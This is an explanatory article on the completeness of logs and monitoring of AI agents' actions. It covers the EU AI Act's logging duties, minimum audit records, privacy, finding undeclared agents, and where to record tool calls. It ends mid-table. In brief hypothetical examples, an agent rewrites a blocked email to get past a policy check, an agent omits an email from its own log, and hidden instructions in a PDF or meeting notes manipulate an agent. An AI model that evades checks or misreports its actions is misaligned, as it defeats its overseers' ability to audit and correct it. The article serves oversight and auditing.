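# Completeness of monitoring and logging of AI agent actions across tools and accounts

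## What it means for a record of an agent's actions to be complete

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. The model only produces text. Separate software, called the harness (also called "scaffolding"), runs the model in a loop. The harness passes the task to the model and reads the reply. If the model requests a tool, the harness carries out the request or forwards it to another system, then returns the result to the model for the next step. Each request, known as a tool call, consists of a tool's name, such as `send_email`, and arguments, such as a recipient and an attachment.

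Many tools work through an account, such as a mailbox, a cloud login or a seat in a customer database. The account may belong to the agent alone, to an employee who lent it, or to a whole team. A channel is any route by which an action can take effect, such as a shell (a command line), a browser, an API (an interface for other programs), an email account or a message to another agent. An agent can use several channels within a few minutes, and the systems behind them keep separate logs or none at all.

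The records of a single action can be spread across several systems. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a firm's document agent emails an attachment to an outside address. At 10:02:11, the firm's authorization server, which issues permissions, logs that a named employee approved a grant for this recipient and this file. At 10:02:14, the agent's own log records the tool name, the recipient, the grant number, a hash of the attachment (a fingerprint that changes if the file does) and a correlation identifier, which lets someone join the entries later. A second later, the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs the delivery and a hash that it computed itself. Without the gateway's entry, the agent's own log would be the only evidence that the email left.

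In the simplest sense, a record is complete if it includes every action the agent took through any channel, though people who ask for a complete record usually want more than that.

### From reading to acting

How much an incomplete record matters depends on what the agent's tools can do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts tools into perception tools, which access and read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent, such as by editing files, sending emails or steering drones. It reports that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total usage between November 2024 and February 2026. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) repeats the figure without its definition, as a share of the tools that agents use.

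Stein counted downloads. The data set holds 177,436 tools on 19,388 public servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which a developer wraps a capability, such as a calendar or a browser, so that any compatible agent can call it. Monthly download counts for 3,854 of those servers came from two public package registries, PyPI and NPM. A download shows that somebody installed a server, whether or not an agent ever called it. Each installation also counts as one use of every tool on the server, so a package with one reading tool and nine acting ones raises the action share even if the agent only reads. The counts leave out remotely hosted servers and installations from private mirrors or caches. Stein warns that the numbers may mostly reflect what developers try out rather than what firms run in production. Action tools make up 36% of published tools, as opposed to downloaded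 ones. *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the same study, gives the starting share as 24% in a caption and does not explain the difference.

The figure is decent evidence that developers increasingly equip agents to change things, but it doesn't directly measure what share of agents' actions changed anything. The upward trend looks fairly solid, because the action share rose even further among tools from registered companies, from 21% to 71%, and total downloads went from about 80,000 to 14 million between January 2025 and February 2026.

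Most of the rise came from general-purpose tools, above all browser automation and computer control, which may matter more for record-keeping than the size of the rise. A log of calls to a tool that only transfers a cryptocurrency is nearly a log of the transfers themselves, but a tool that runs code can do almost anything, and one call to it can set off hundreds of changes. Stein concedes that counting tools cannot reveal what agents do with the general-purpose ones, and a log that records only "ran script" doesn't reveal it either.

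### Five questions inside one word

Claims that an organisation "logs" or "monitors" its agents tend to run together five questions:

1. Was the action recorded at all?
2. Does the record hold enough detail to reconstruct what happened?
3. Can someone tie the action to one particular agent?
4. Did a monitor examine it? (A monitor is a person, rule or model that looks through records or live actions and flags some of them.)
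5. Did a person look at what the monitor flagged?

An insurer can truthfully say that it logs its agents' database access even when the log doesn't show what an agent did or which agent did it, or when no one has reviewed the entry. Suppose an agent queries the customer database and the log holds only the line "database query, 14:02". The action counts as recorded, but without the query itself and the rows it returned, nobody can tell whether the agent looked up one policyholder or copied fifty thousand. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) describes such an action as covered but not recoverable. If the insurer adds both fields, the entry still doesn't identify the agent, because the query ran under a service account, a login meant for software, that six agents share. If each agent then gets its own identifier, the query can still go unnoticed, because the monitor, a model that reads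 the logs overnight, receives shell commands and outgoing email but no database entries. Once the insurer adds those entries, the monitor flags the query, but the alert joins a queue of several thousand that two analysts work through from the top.

A complete record includes the context of each action as well as its fields. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message, and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. A log of only successful actions would show a customer query followed by an email, so an auditor could not tell whether the agent followed the policy from the start or tried to get around it.

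*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) made some of these distinctions earlier. It separates agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, which correspond roughly to attribution, examination and the record itself. Srikumar and Nguyen treat human review, which is easier to overlook, as a step that requires its own resources. They point to security operations centres, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the ones that matter.

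An action can be monitored without being logged, as when a filter inspects tool calls before they run and no system stores them. But a monitor that works from a log misses any action the log omits. If a tenth of the actions never reached the log, a monitor that reads every entry has still seen at most nine-tenths of what the agents did. The statement "we review 100% of logged sessions" can therefore be true even when some actions were never reviewed.

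The first question is whether the log includes every action the agent took. The log alone cannot answer this, because an unrecorded action leaves no entry, whereas a missing argument leaves an empty field in an existing one.

### Why ordinary application logs fall short

In a conventional application, a programmer writes the steps in advance and adds log lines at the points that matter. Someone who knows the code knows roughly which entries to expect and can notice when one is missing. An agent's model chooses its own steps, so there is no fixed sequence to compare the log with. The draft specification of the Model Context Protocol describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own interpretation of the task. It also allows the set of available tools to change over time.

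The same specification recommends, but does not require, that the calling software log tool usage for audit. It also has no protocol-level session, so a server cannot rely on the connection to link one call to the next. An ordinary server log may therefore contain every call an agent made but give no way to tell which calls belonged to the same task.

When an agent acts through an employee's login, the receiving system logs the correct account, but the entry suggests that the employee acted. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that shared service accounts and borrowed user tokens (digital passes that stand in for a login) make attribution difficult, and calls for each agent to have a unique identity and a named owner.

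Agents also start other agents. In an example from Nian and colleagues, agent A hands a task to agent B, B picks a third-party skill (a packaged set of instructions and code), and the skill calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records B's call, but not that A began the task or that B chose the skill while running.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that agents work at a speed and scale that defeat traditional monitoring. It also argues that developers can build agents to record their own activity automatically and in detail, which may make an agent's conduct easier to follow than a human's. A harness already handles every tool call that passes through it, and employers have no equivalent for their staff. However, such a record comes from the party being examined and covers only what went through the harness.

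Nian and colleagues argue that for most deployed agent systems, no one can say with confidence what happened, whether it broke a policy and who was responsible. Their own evidence for this is indirect. They scanned six open-source agent projects and found 617 security weaknesses, which they take as a sign that the stricter demands of auditing go unmet too. They wrote the scanning tool themselves and, as they acknowledge, looked at no commercial deployments. There are good reasons to expect gaps in the records, but the scan does not measure how large they are.

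### Three uses, and how much completeness each needs

Speed matters most for catching an agent in the act, because a log entry has to reach a monitor while there is still time to intervene. The entry needs little detail. An unfamiliar destination and an odd volume of data may be enough to raise an alarm, and investigators can establish who was responsible later. Every channel must be monitored, however, because activity on an unmonitored channel won't raise an alarm. Infosecurity Magazine contrasts a test at the UK AI Security Institute, where staff contained an agent within an hour after monitoring picked up unusual outbound traffic, with an intrusion in Australia that the affected agency learned of nearly three months later.

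An investigator who arrives after an incident has more time and needs far more detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information needed to tell the possible causes of a failure apart. For the model, this includes the full prompts, the outside material it read, its reasoning traces (the intermediate text it writes before acting) and its outputs. For the harness, it includes each component's inputs and outputs, since a fault there can look like a fault in the model. For example, a coding agent may leave a bug alone because the harness never passed on the error message. For each tool, it includes what the agent attempted, what the tool returned, the tool's state before and afterwards, and how the agent got access, whether with a user's credentials, the developer's credentials or an account it created itself.

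Some of this never enters an activity log. Ezell and colleagues note that when an agent works through a browser and the log consists of screenshots, the log may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Reasoning traces are also limited, because the text a model writes does not always match how it reached its answer.

Detection and reconstruction call for different records. Srikumar and Nguyen want firms to monitor high-stakes agents closely and others lightly, without logging every reasoning step and tool call, because storing and processing it all becomes impractical. Ezell and colleagues want developers to store complete inputs and outputs by default, at least for an initial period. The selective approach is sensible for detection, but for reconstruction it relies on the incident coming from an agent somebody had already marked as risky.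 An agent that summarises meeting notes may seem harmless, but an attacker can manipulate it by hiding instructions in the notes.

The standard for completeness is highest when a record must prove something to an outsider, such as a customer, an auditor or a regulator. The record can have fewer fields than an investigator wants, but the outsider needs assurance that nothing is missing. Zhao gives the example of a firm that says a person approves every external email, and narrows this to a claim that can be checked: every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March was covered by a grant that named the recipient and the file and that a signed-in person had approved beforehand. A single such email without a matching grant would refute the claim. In Zhao's constructed case, the gateway delivered one after a confirmation in the agent's chat window, and the authorization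 server's log, assumed complete for the period, contains no matching grant.

Supporting the claim is much harder. Suppose that in March the agent either sent three emails, all with approval, or also sent a fourth without approval and left it out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so no rule based only on that log can correctly declare the claim supported. Signing the log does not help, because a signature protects the entries that exist but does not show whether any were left out. In Zhao's case, a signed agent log verifies perfectly and lists three emails, while a gateway log shows four. Even the gateway log does not establish that the agent sent the fourth email, because a person may also have used the agent's account.

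Support therefore requires evidence that would expose any unrecorded violation. The natural candidate is a record written by a system that neither the agent nor the team running it controls, at a point that every relevant action must pass. Zhao's proofs assume that this system accurately records whatever passes through it, and Zhao has not tested the method on a running agent. The logic is sound under that assumption, but it is an open question for any real deployment whether there is a point that every action must pass. Where there is, the records can establish that an employee approved a given file for a given recipient before it went out, but not what the employee understood when approving it.

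## Deciding what must be recorded: law, standards and privacy

Someone has to decide which log entries should exist before anyone can look for missing ones. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, partly settles this for some agents by setting logging duties for systems it classes as high-risk.

### The logging duties in the EU AI Act

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications. They must also help the provider, which puts the system on the market, to monitor it after sale, and the deployer, which uses it, to monitor its operation. Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, so it doesn't specify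 which fields to record when an agent moves money or deletes files. The biometric logs must hold at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result.

Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. The period must also suit the system's intended purpose, and other law, particularly data protection law, can override the minimum. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

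These duties cover only logs that the high-risk system itself generates. On a plain reading, they don't oblige anyone to keep a mail gateway's log, which in Zhao's example was the record that exposed a missing email. The words "under their control" also limit the duties when an agent works through other firms' services. If an agent books travel on a supplier's website, the supplier may hold the only independent record of the booking, and neither article requires the supplier to keep it.

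These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because of the product they belong to. The amendment left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear how this exemption will work for agents, since a supplier may replace the model or add tools every few weeks.

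An agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act if its provider intends it for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or the pricing of life and health insurance. An insurer's agent that sets health premiums would normally qualify, but one that only summarises correspondence would not. A provider can claim an exemption for a listed use that poses no significant risk of harm, but it must document its assessment of that risk before it markets the system.

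The product route covers safety components of products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I and need a third-party conformity assessment. The 2026 amendment excludes software that serves only convenience, automation or similar non-safety purposes, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. It also lets the Commission limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 for products whose safety laws already give equivalent protection. Machinery is now treated separately, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules.

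The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these tests. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats intended purpose as decisive and assesses complex and agentic systems as a whole. Enzai, a compliance-software firm, takes this to mean that an orchestrating agent and the sub-agents it directs towards a high-risk decision form one system. If so, logging only the orchestrator would not be enough. The guidelines are not law, but Secure Privacy, another vendor, expects market authorities to use them as a starting point. It also reports that the Commission plans to finalise them by the end of 2026.

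Buyers can also take on the provider's duties without noticing. For example, a firm that turns a general office agent into a recruitment tool can become the provider, and must then ensure the system can log events. Under the amended Article 25, the original supplier must hand over technical documentation, describe known failure modes and give technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

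### What Article 12 leaves open

A firm could satisfy Article 12 and still be unable to prove that a person approves every external email. Zhao objects that the article doesn't identify which records would settle such a claim or who should write them. Zhao wants the firm to specify four things before anyone opens a log: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

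The law covers both face recognition and credit scoring, so it can hardly prescribe something as specific as a mail gateway. *Record-keeping*, a compliance guide from the appliedAI Institute, advises firms to work out which data to record from their risk assessment and the system's intended purpose. This is sensible for known risks, but if the risk assessment overlooks a channel, the log will probably omit it too.

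*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging the usual system events (inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors) does not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems share high-risk work. It attributes many serious failures to confusion about roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. An investigator would want to know about these problems, but the legal argument is weaker because Article 12 requires logging only of events relevant to its stated purposes, and requires the identity of human reviewers only for biometric systems.

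Technical standards may fill some of the gap. Zhao reports that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, has been at the final-draft stage since 28 August 2026. At the end of September, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC listed prEN 18229-1, the logging part of a framework on AI trustworthiness, as under approval. The European text could carry more legal weight, because a provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference. Zhao had not been able to read either draft, so it is unclear whether they specify which records must be kept and who must write them. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 12 and 26.

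Outside the EU, the texts that address AI logs most directly tend to be guidance. A report on managing the risks of agents surveys several of them. It accompanies the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, calls for traceability in its AI Principles. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, tells operators in a framework to keep logs of system and user activity. China's computer emergency response centre recommends a complete log-audit mechanism for OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

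Bengio and colleagues conclude that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a system's decisions. Article 12 of the EU AI Act supports only part of this conclusion. It requires automatic recording, but it has no provision on tampering, and the traceability it requires is what is "appropriate to the intended purpose" rather than full reconstruction.

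Binding duties are more likely to apply to agents through laws about a sector or a kind of data. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a guide for corporate security chiefs, mentions HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, alongside the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A hospital still has its duties over patient records when an agent, rather than a nurse, opens the file.

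### A minimum record for one action

Published lists of what to log overlap, but each leaves something out. Bengio and colleagues ask developers to capture inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. TechTarget adds identity, time and model version, but lists tool calls without their parameters. Zhao finds the same omission in an IETF draft on agent identity, whose minimum audit fields include the action requested but not, for instance, an email's recipient. According to Zhao, the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a non-profit's list of security risks, does ask developers to log such parameters.

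| Item | Bengio and colleagues | TechTarget | Zhao's sample record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Agent or user | Under a separate principle | Yes | Both |
| Version | Not listed | Model and policy settings | Agent |
| Input | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tool and arguments | Both | Tool only | Both |
| Permission | Not listed | Policy enforcement | Grant and issuer |
| Reasoning | Yes | Yes | No |
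| Result | Output and outcome | Output and status | No; the gateway logs delivery |
| Correlation identifier | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

A minimum record can combine these lists and keep only the items that help establish what happened in a single action. In the invented example below, an insurer's claims agent emails a medical report to an outside assessor.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
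| Times of request and result | 4 March 2026, 10:02:14 and 10:02:15 UTC | Places the action in sequence |
| Correlation identifier | task-8841 | Joins this entry to other systems' logs |
| Agent identity | claims-agent, instance 07 | Separates it from other agents on the account |
| Versions in force | Model 4.1, tool set 12, email policy 3 | Shows which system acted and which rules applied |
| Principal | Employee 5520; no parent agent | Shows for whom the agent acted |
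| Tool and account | `send_email`, claims mailbox | Leads to the receiving system's entry |
| Arguments that determine the effect | To assessor@clinic.example; file MR-2207; file hash 9f2c… | Shows what went where |
| Authorisation | Grant g-118 from the authorization server | Lets an auditor check the approval |
| Result | Gateway accepted the message; message ID 77120 | Separates an attempt from an effect |
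| Pointer to context | Trace 8841, expires 3 June 2026 | Leads to prompts, documents and reasoning |

The version field is easy to forget, but if the insurer tightens its email policy in May, an auditor in June will need that field to see which rule applied in March. Each blocked or failed attempt should get its own record under the same correlation identifier.

The record leaves out the agent's reasoning, which an investigator needs to understand why the agent sent the report but not to establish that it did. The hash identifies the report, so the log doesn't need to contain a patient's medical details either.

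Even a fully completed record contains only what the harness reported. Zhao therefore recommends naming a second system, such as a gateway, to record each class of consequential action. Its record should keep only the fields needed for the verdict, with limits on access and retention. For this email, the gateway could log the time, the sending client, the recipient, the file hash and the message ID.

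### Whether to record everything

The main argument for recording everything is that a firm can later delete data it doesn't need but cannot recover data it never recorded. Suppose the claims agent chose the wrong assessor because a claimant's PDF contained a hidden instruction. The minimum record would show the recipient and the grant, and it might look normal. To find the cause, an investigator would need the text of the PDF and the agent's next steps, which is why Bengio and colleagues want developers to record how retrieved information influenced decisions. Ezell and colleagues prefer to store complete inputs and outputs for the same reason.

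The main argument against full logging is that the log itself becomes dangerous. Tool arguments can contain passwords and access keys, and prompts can contain whatever a user pastes in. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that this makes logs an attack surface that needs its own protection. At the insurer, a full log would create a second store of medical files outside the claims database, perhaps with weaker access rules.

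Full logs also record the people who work with agents. If an agent operates in an employee's mailbox, its trace may show what she asked for, when she was working, how often she corrected the agent and what her colleagues wrote to her. An employer that keeps the trace for a good reason may still be tempted to use it for performance reviews. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites research by Chappidi and colleagues, which found that record-keeping for accountability can change how an organisation works, create surveillance concerns and provoke resistance.

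The GDPR's principle of data minimisation, which limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, still applies under the AI Act. The AI Act also requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen treats the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs as a baseline for retention schedules. The minimum applies to whatever the system logs automatically, so a provider that designs its agent to log full prompts may commit its customers to keeping them for six months, unless data protection law requires otherwise. Firms therefore have to apply data minimisation when they design the log, because setting a deletion schedule afterwards is too late.

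Redaction works best for secrets. An investigator needs to know which access key the agent used but rarely needs the key itself, so the harness can log the key's identifier instead. Personal data is harder to redact because the investigator may need it. A recipient's address, for example, determines whether the email was allowed. In one of Zhao's cases, missing fields and a lost server log make it impossible to reach a verdict on an email, and deleting the recipient could have the same result. Replacing the address with a consistent pseudonym still allows records from two systems to be matched, if both use the same pseudonym. A plain hash protects short values, such as policy numbers, less than it seems to, because anyone can hash every possible number and compare the results.

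Restricting access preserves more of the evidence. Shi and DiFranzo propose separate views for different readers, all tied to the same action identifier and source record. A developer would see the detailed steps, while an outsider affected by an action might see only that action, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and a way to seek a correction. This limits casual snooping, but the full record still exists, so an intruder can steal it and the employer can change the access rules later.

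Firms may also neglect the outsider's view. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that 37 clearly described monitoring traces but only one clearly described a way to contest an action. They chose sources rich in technical detail and could not see undisclosed controls, so the counts reflect what people publish rather than what firms have built.

Keeping logs for a short time reduces how much an intruder can steal at once, but investigators must then discover incidents before the logs are deleted. The Australian agency mentioned earlier learned of an intrusion nearly three months after it happened, and a thirty-day limit would have destroyed the evidence by then. Keeping logs for six months would have been enough in that case, but not for an auditor who checks March's emails the following January. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can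 order operators under its supervision to retain data, but this cannot restore data they have already deleted.

Keeping fuller records only for consequential actions may be the most economical compromise, but it depends on recognising those actions in time. A rule based on whether an action changes data would miss an agent that reads fifty thousand customer files, and calls to general-purpose tools are hard to classify. A harmful action may also result from an earlier step that looked harmless, as with the claimant's PDF.

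A combination handles these problems better. The insurer could write a minimum record for every action, including reads, and keep it for at least six months. It could store the full context separately, with secrets removed, for a few weeks. If a task included a consequential action, a monitor raised an alert or someone disputed the result, the insurer would move that task's context into longer storage under tighter access. Because the email to the assessor was a consequential action, the insurer would still have the PDF that caused it, even if nobody noticed the error until June.

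This arrangement would still lose the context of a harmful task that triggered none of those conditions before the few weeks ran out. Zhao outlines, but has not run, an experiment that could help measure how often that happens. The experimenter would plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete selected fields or whole records, and count how many verdicts are still correct. An insurer could try this on its own logs before deciding what to redact and when to delete it.

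## Finding every channel and choosing where to record it

The insurer can record only the agents and channels it knows about, so it needs an inventory of both before it decides where to record them. Asking each team which agents it runs can miss some, because people forget the helper that someone set up in spring, don't think of a feature in purchased software as an agent, or assume that another team has already reported it. *State of Observability 2026* (2026), by Splunk, which sells monitoring software, draws on a survey of 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 38% of them said their organisation had no clearly defined ownership of AI monitoring. In the same survey, 42% said their main challenge in observing AI was that a different team was responsible for it. If nobody is sure who monitors the agents, a questionnaire about them will probably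 have gaps too.

### Building the inventory

A safer method starts from the traces that agents leave even when nobody has declared them. An agent needs access to the systems it changes and a model that somebody usually pays for, so access records and bills can reveal it. The inventory should have one row for each combination of agent and channel, because an agent with a shell, a mailbox and a browser has three places where its record can fail. Each row names the owner, harness, model, credential and, in the last column, the systems that record the channel, so a blank there marks a gap.

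Credentials are the best place to start. The insurer can list each important system's API keys, service accounts and OAuth grants (permissions that let an application act in a user's account), note when each was last used, and work out which software uses it. If nobody recognises a key that made 3,000 requests last night, someone should investigate. This search misses an agent that works in a browser where an employee has already signed in, because the agent has no credential of its own.

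Network logs can reveal some of those agents. The insurer can search the logs for connections to model providers' addresses, which is easier because the market is concentrated. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that almost all ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The search should also cover cloud platforms that resell these models. A connection to a provider shows only that a machine used a model, and an employee chatting with one produces similar traffic. Hours of requests at short intervals, mixed with connections to other systems, suggest an agent.

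Next, the finance department can check model API bills. Providers commonly break usage down by key or project, so the department can match each line to a row in the inventory. It should also check expense claims, since employees can buy a subscription with a company card. But a flat-rate subscription doesn't show how many agents depend on it, and a model running on the firm's own hardware produces no bill.

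Software lists help with those cases. Device-management tools list the programs and browser extensions on each laptop, and code repositories list the packages developers have installed. The Model Context Protocol configuration files on a laptop show which tool servers an agent on that machine can call. The insurer should also look for agent features in the settings of the online services it buys. In an article on a survey by the security vendor Darktrace, the Cloud Security Alliance tells security teams to look for agents across cloud services, purchased online software, the network, employees' devices and the supply chain.

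The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of how many agents both missed. Suppose the credential search finds 60 agents and the network search finds 50, with 40 found by both. The credential search found 40 of the network search's 50 agents, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all agents, the total is about 75. The two searches found 70 different agents between them, so both missed about five. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent, but they aren't. Both tend to miss agents that run on a vendor's servers, so the true number missed is probably higher.

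The insurer should ask the teams about their agents only after completing these searches. The teams can identify each agent's owner and purpose, and any agents that the searches found but no team declared show how far to trust future declarations. Under30CEO, a business website, recommends reviewing agents monthly and pausing any without a clear owner until someone takes responsibility for them. Pausing is a good idea for most agents, but a month is a long time between reviews when an employee can connect a new agent in minutes. The insurer can automate the credential and network searches, run them daily, and use the monthly meeting to review what they find.

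### Agents that these searches tend to miss

Agents inside purchased software are hard to find because they run on the vendor's servers, usually with the vendor's model account. The buyer therefore sees no model traffic on its network and no model usage on its bills. HubSpot's Breeze, which Staufer and colleagues use as a case study, lets businesses create agents by filling in templates. Someone in marketing could set one up without a developer, and a change in the customer data could then trigger it in the background. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform cannot anticipate every use and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model's behaviour. Under the GDPR, a vendor that processes personal data for the insurer must disclose its subcontractors. If the list includes a model provider, the insurer has reason to ask what the product does with the model.

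Local and custom setups present the opposite problem, because everything happens on one machine. A developer can run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on a workstation with a home-made harness. Seven of the 30 agents in the index have an open-source framework or harness, which people can modify and run under another name. Searching for known product names will not find these setups, but searching for tool-server configurations or unusual use of graphics processors may find them.

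Sub-agents are also easy to overlook because the parent agent starts them during a task, lets them use its credential and ends them minutes later, so a daily search will not list them. The inventory should instead record which agents can start others, what access they can pass on, and whether the harness gives each sub-agent its own entry.

A contractor's agent runs on the contractor's platform and enters the insurer's systems through a guest account or supplier login. The insurer can log what the account does in those systems but has no access to the agent's harness or prompts. It can list external accounts, ask which ones are operated by software, and use the contract to require access to the contractor's logs. Without that clause, it may have to ask for the logs after an incident, when the contractor has a reason to be cautious about sharing them.

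Firms that build agents also run them in training and evaluation. Engineers may leave these runs out of an inventory because they regard them as experiments, and the runs are often in separate cloud accounts that the production monitors don't cover. An agent in a test can still change real systems if the test environment has internet access or a working credential. The agent that UK AI Security Institute staff contained after an alert about outbound traffic was in a test. The inventory should therefore include the accounts and job schedulers used for these runs, and list the connections out of them.

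### Six places to record an action

Once the insurer knows its channels, it can choose where to record each of them. Suppose its accounts agent handles an invoice for €4,200 from a garage that repaired a customer's car. The agent opens the PDF in the document store, then runs `reconcile.py`, a script a finance employee wrote last year, on its virtual machine. The script checks the total against the repair order, sends the garage's VAT number to an outside checking service, and prints the amount and account number to use. Because the invoice has a new bank account number, the script also overwrites the old one in a supplier file on the same machine. The agent types the details into the bank's web page, submits the payment and emails the garage to say the money is on its way.

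The agent reaches the document store and the mailbox through a tool gateway. The shell and the browser are part of the harness.

The model API is the interface through which the harness sends text to the model and receives its replies. A record made here would contain the invoice's text, the command to run the script, the contents of the bank's page and the email. Recording at the API is a convenient way to collect prompts and written reasoning from many agents at once. However, the record contains the model's requests for actions, and the harness may block a request or the tool may fail. The harness normally reports this in its next message to the model, so the record will miss it if the task stops before that message is sent.

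The provider controls its own log of these exchanges and decides how long to keep it. A firm that wants its own copy can send an agent's model calls through a proxy if the firm can configure that agent's model connection. Storage is the main cost, because many harnesses resend the whole conversation with each request. If a task has 40 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the requests contain 820,000 tokens in total, of which only 40,000 are new.

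The harness can log the task, every tool call that passes through it, and each call's arguments and result or error. It can also log the attempts it blocks, which never reach any other system. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) argues that developers of agent frameworks apply logging inconsistently because they scatter it through the code. It proposes attaching a single audit function to the relevant operations, to run before each one, after it, and when it fails. The entry written beforehand is valuable because it survives if the program crashes partway through. But the paper's sample code for that entry stores only the time, the session, the function's name and the phase, although the design also calls for parameters. For the invoice, the entry would show that the agent ran a shell command but not which one.

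For `reconcile.py`, even a detailed harness log would record only the command and whatever the script printed. The log takes little storage compared with the model's full prompts, but developers have to add logging to every harness the firm uses. The team that runs the agent, or the vendor of a purchased product, controls the log and could leave things out of it.

A tool server carries out agents' tool calls, and a gateway sits between the agents and many such servers. Under the Model Context Protocol, the harness requests a list of the server's tools, then sends calls and receives the results. A gateway that relays these messages can log them in the same form for every agent, regardless of its harness. A platform or security team can run the gateway separately from the teams that own the agents.

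The gateway misses the harness's own tools, here the shell and the browser, and any tool servers that the harness starts on the same machine and connects to directly. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents supported the protocol, but developers often promoted their own connectors over open servers, and a gateway built for the protocol may not handle those connectors. The insurer can close one gap by keeping the mailbox credential in the gateway, so that the agent has no other way to send email. However, the gateway is an extra service to maintain, and it can slow every agent down, or stop them all if it fails.

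The operating system can record which programs start, which files they change and which addresses they contact. Of the six places, only this one would record the change to the supplier file. The entry would show that `reconcile.py` wrote to the file at 09:14 but not which number it replaced, so an investigator would also need a backup. The payment would appear only as a browser's encrypted connection to the bank. The infrastructure team controls these records on the firm's own machines but can't collect them from a vendor's. The records are also bulky, since a busy computer opens files constantly. Running each agent in its own container or under its own system user helps by separating its activity from everything else on the machine.

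The network exit is the firewall or proxy through which traffic leaves the firm. A record there includes connections that nobody thought to log elsewhere, such as the script's request to the VAT service. Most of this traffic is encrypted, so the network team can see the destination, time and volume but not the payment amount. The team could decrypt the traffic, but that takes computing power, breaks some applications and exposes employees' other browsing. Recording only destinations takes little computing power. Records at the exit don't include changes made inside the firm or anything an agent does from a vendor's cloud.

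The audit log of the service the agent acts on is the record closest to the action's effect. A bank's log, for example, holds a payment's amount, receiving account and time, regardless of whether an agent, a script or a person submitted it. The log doesn't show why the payment was made, and a shared account may hide who made it. A website's operator often can't tell that a visitor is an agent. Only seven of the 30 agents in the index publish stable browser identifiers and address ranges that a site could check, and six use identifiers like Chrome's. ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its web requests cryptographically.

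The service's operator decides what its log includes. Services often log changes but log reads only if the customer turns this on. Amazon's CloudTrail, for instance, doesn't record access to individual files in Amazon's S3 storage until the customer enables it. The insurer must also arrange an export from each service, sometimes for a fee, and a small supplier may not offer one.

| Recording point | Captures | Misses | Who controls it | Main cost |
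|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model API | Prompts, replies and requested calls | Whether a call took effect; what a script did | Model provider, or the firm through a proxy | Storage of long, repetitive and sensitive text |
| Harness | Task, calls, arguments, results, blocked attempts | Effects inside scripts; agents in other harnesses | Team or vendor that runs the agent | Developers' time for each harness |
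| Tool server or gateway | Calls and results of every connected agent | Built-in tools; direct and local connections | Server's operator, or a platform or security team | A service that can delay or stop agents |
| Operating system | Programs, file changes, connections | Meaning of actions; vendors' machines | Infrastructure team | Very high volume |
| Network exit | Destinations, times, volumes | Encrypted content; internal actions | Network team | Low for destinations, high for decryption |
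| Service's audit log | Effects in that service | Reasons; attempts that never arrived; often reads | Service's operator | An export, and sometimes a fee, for each service |

### What disappears when there is only one record

The next table traces the invoice through all six places. It optimistically assumes that each record works as intended and keeps full arguments.

| Recording point | Read invoice | Run script | Pay | Email garage |
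|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model API | Text of the PDF | Command and printed output | Requested clicks and page contents | Requested email |
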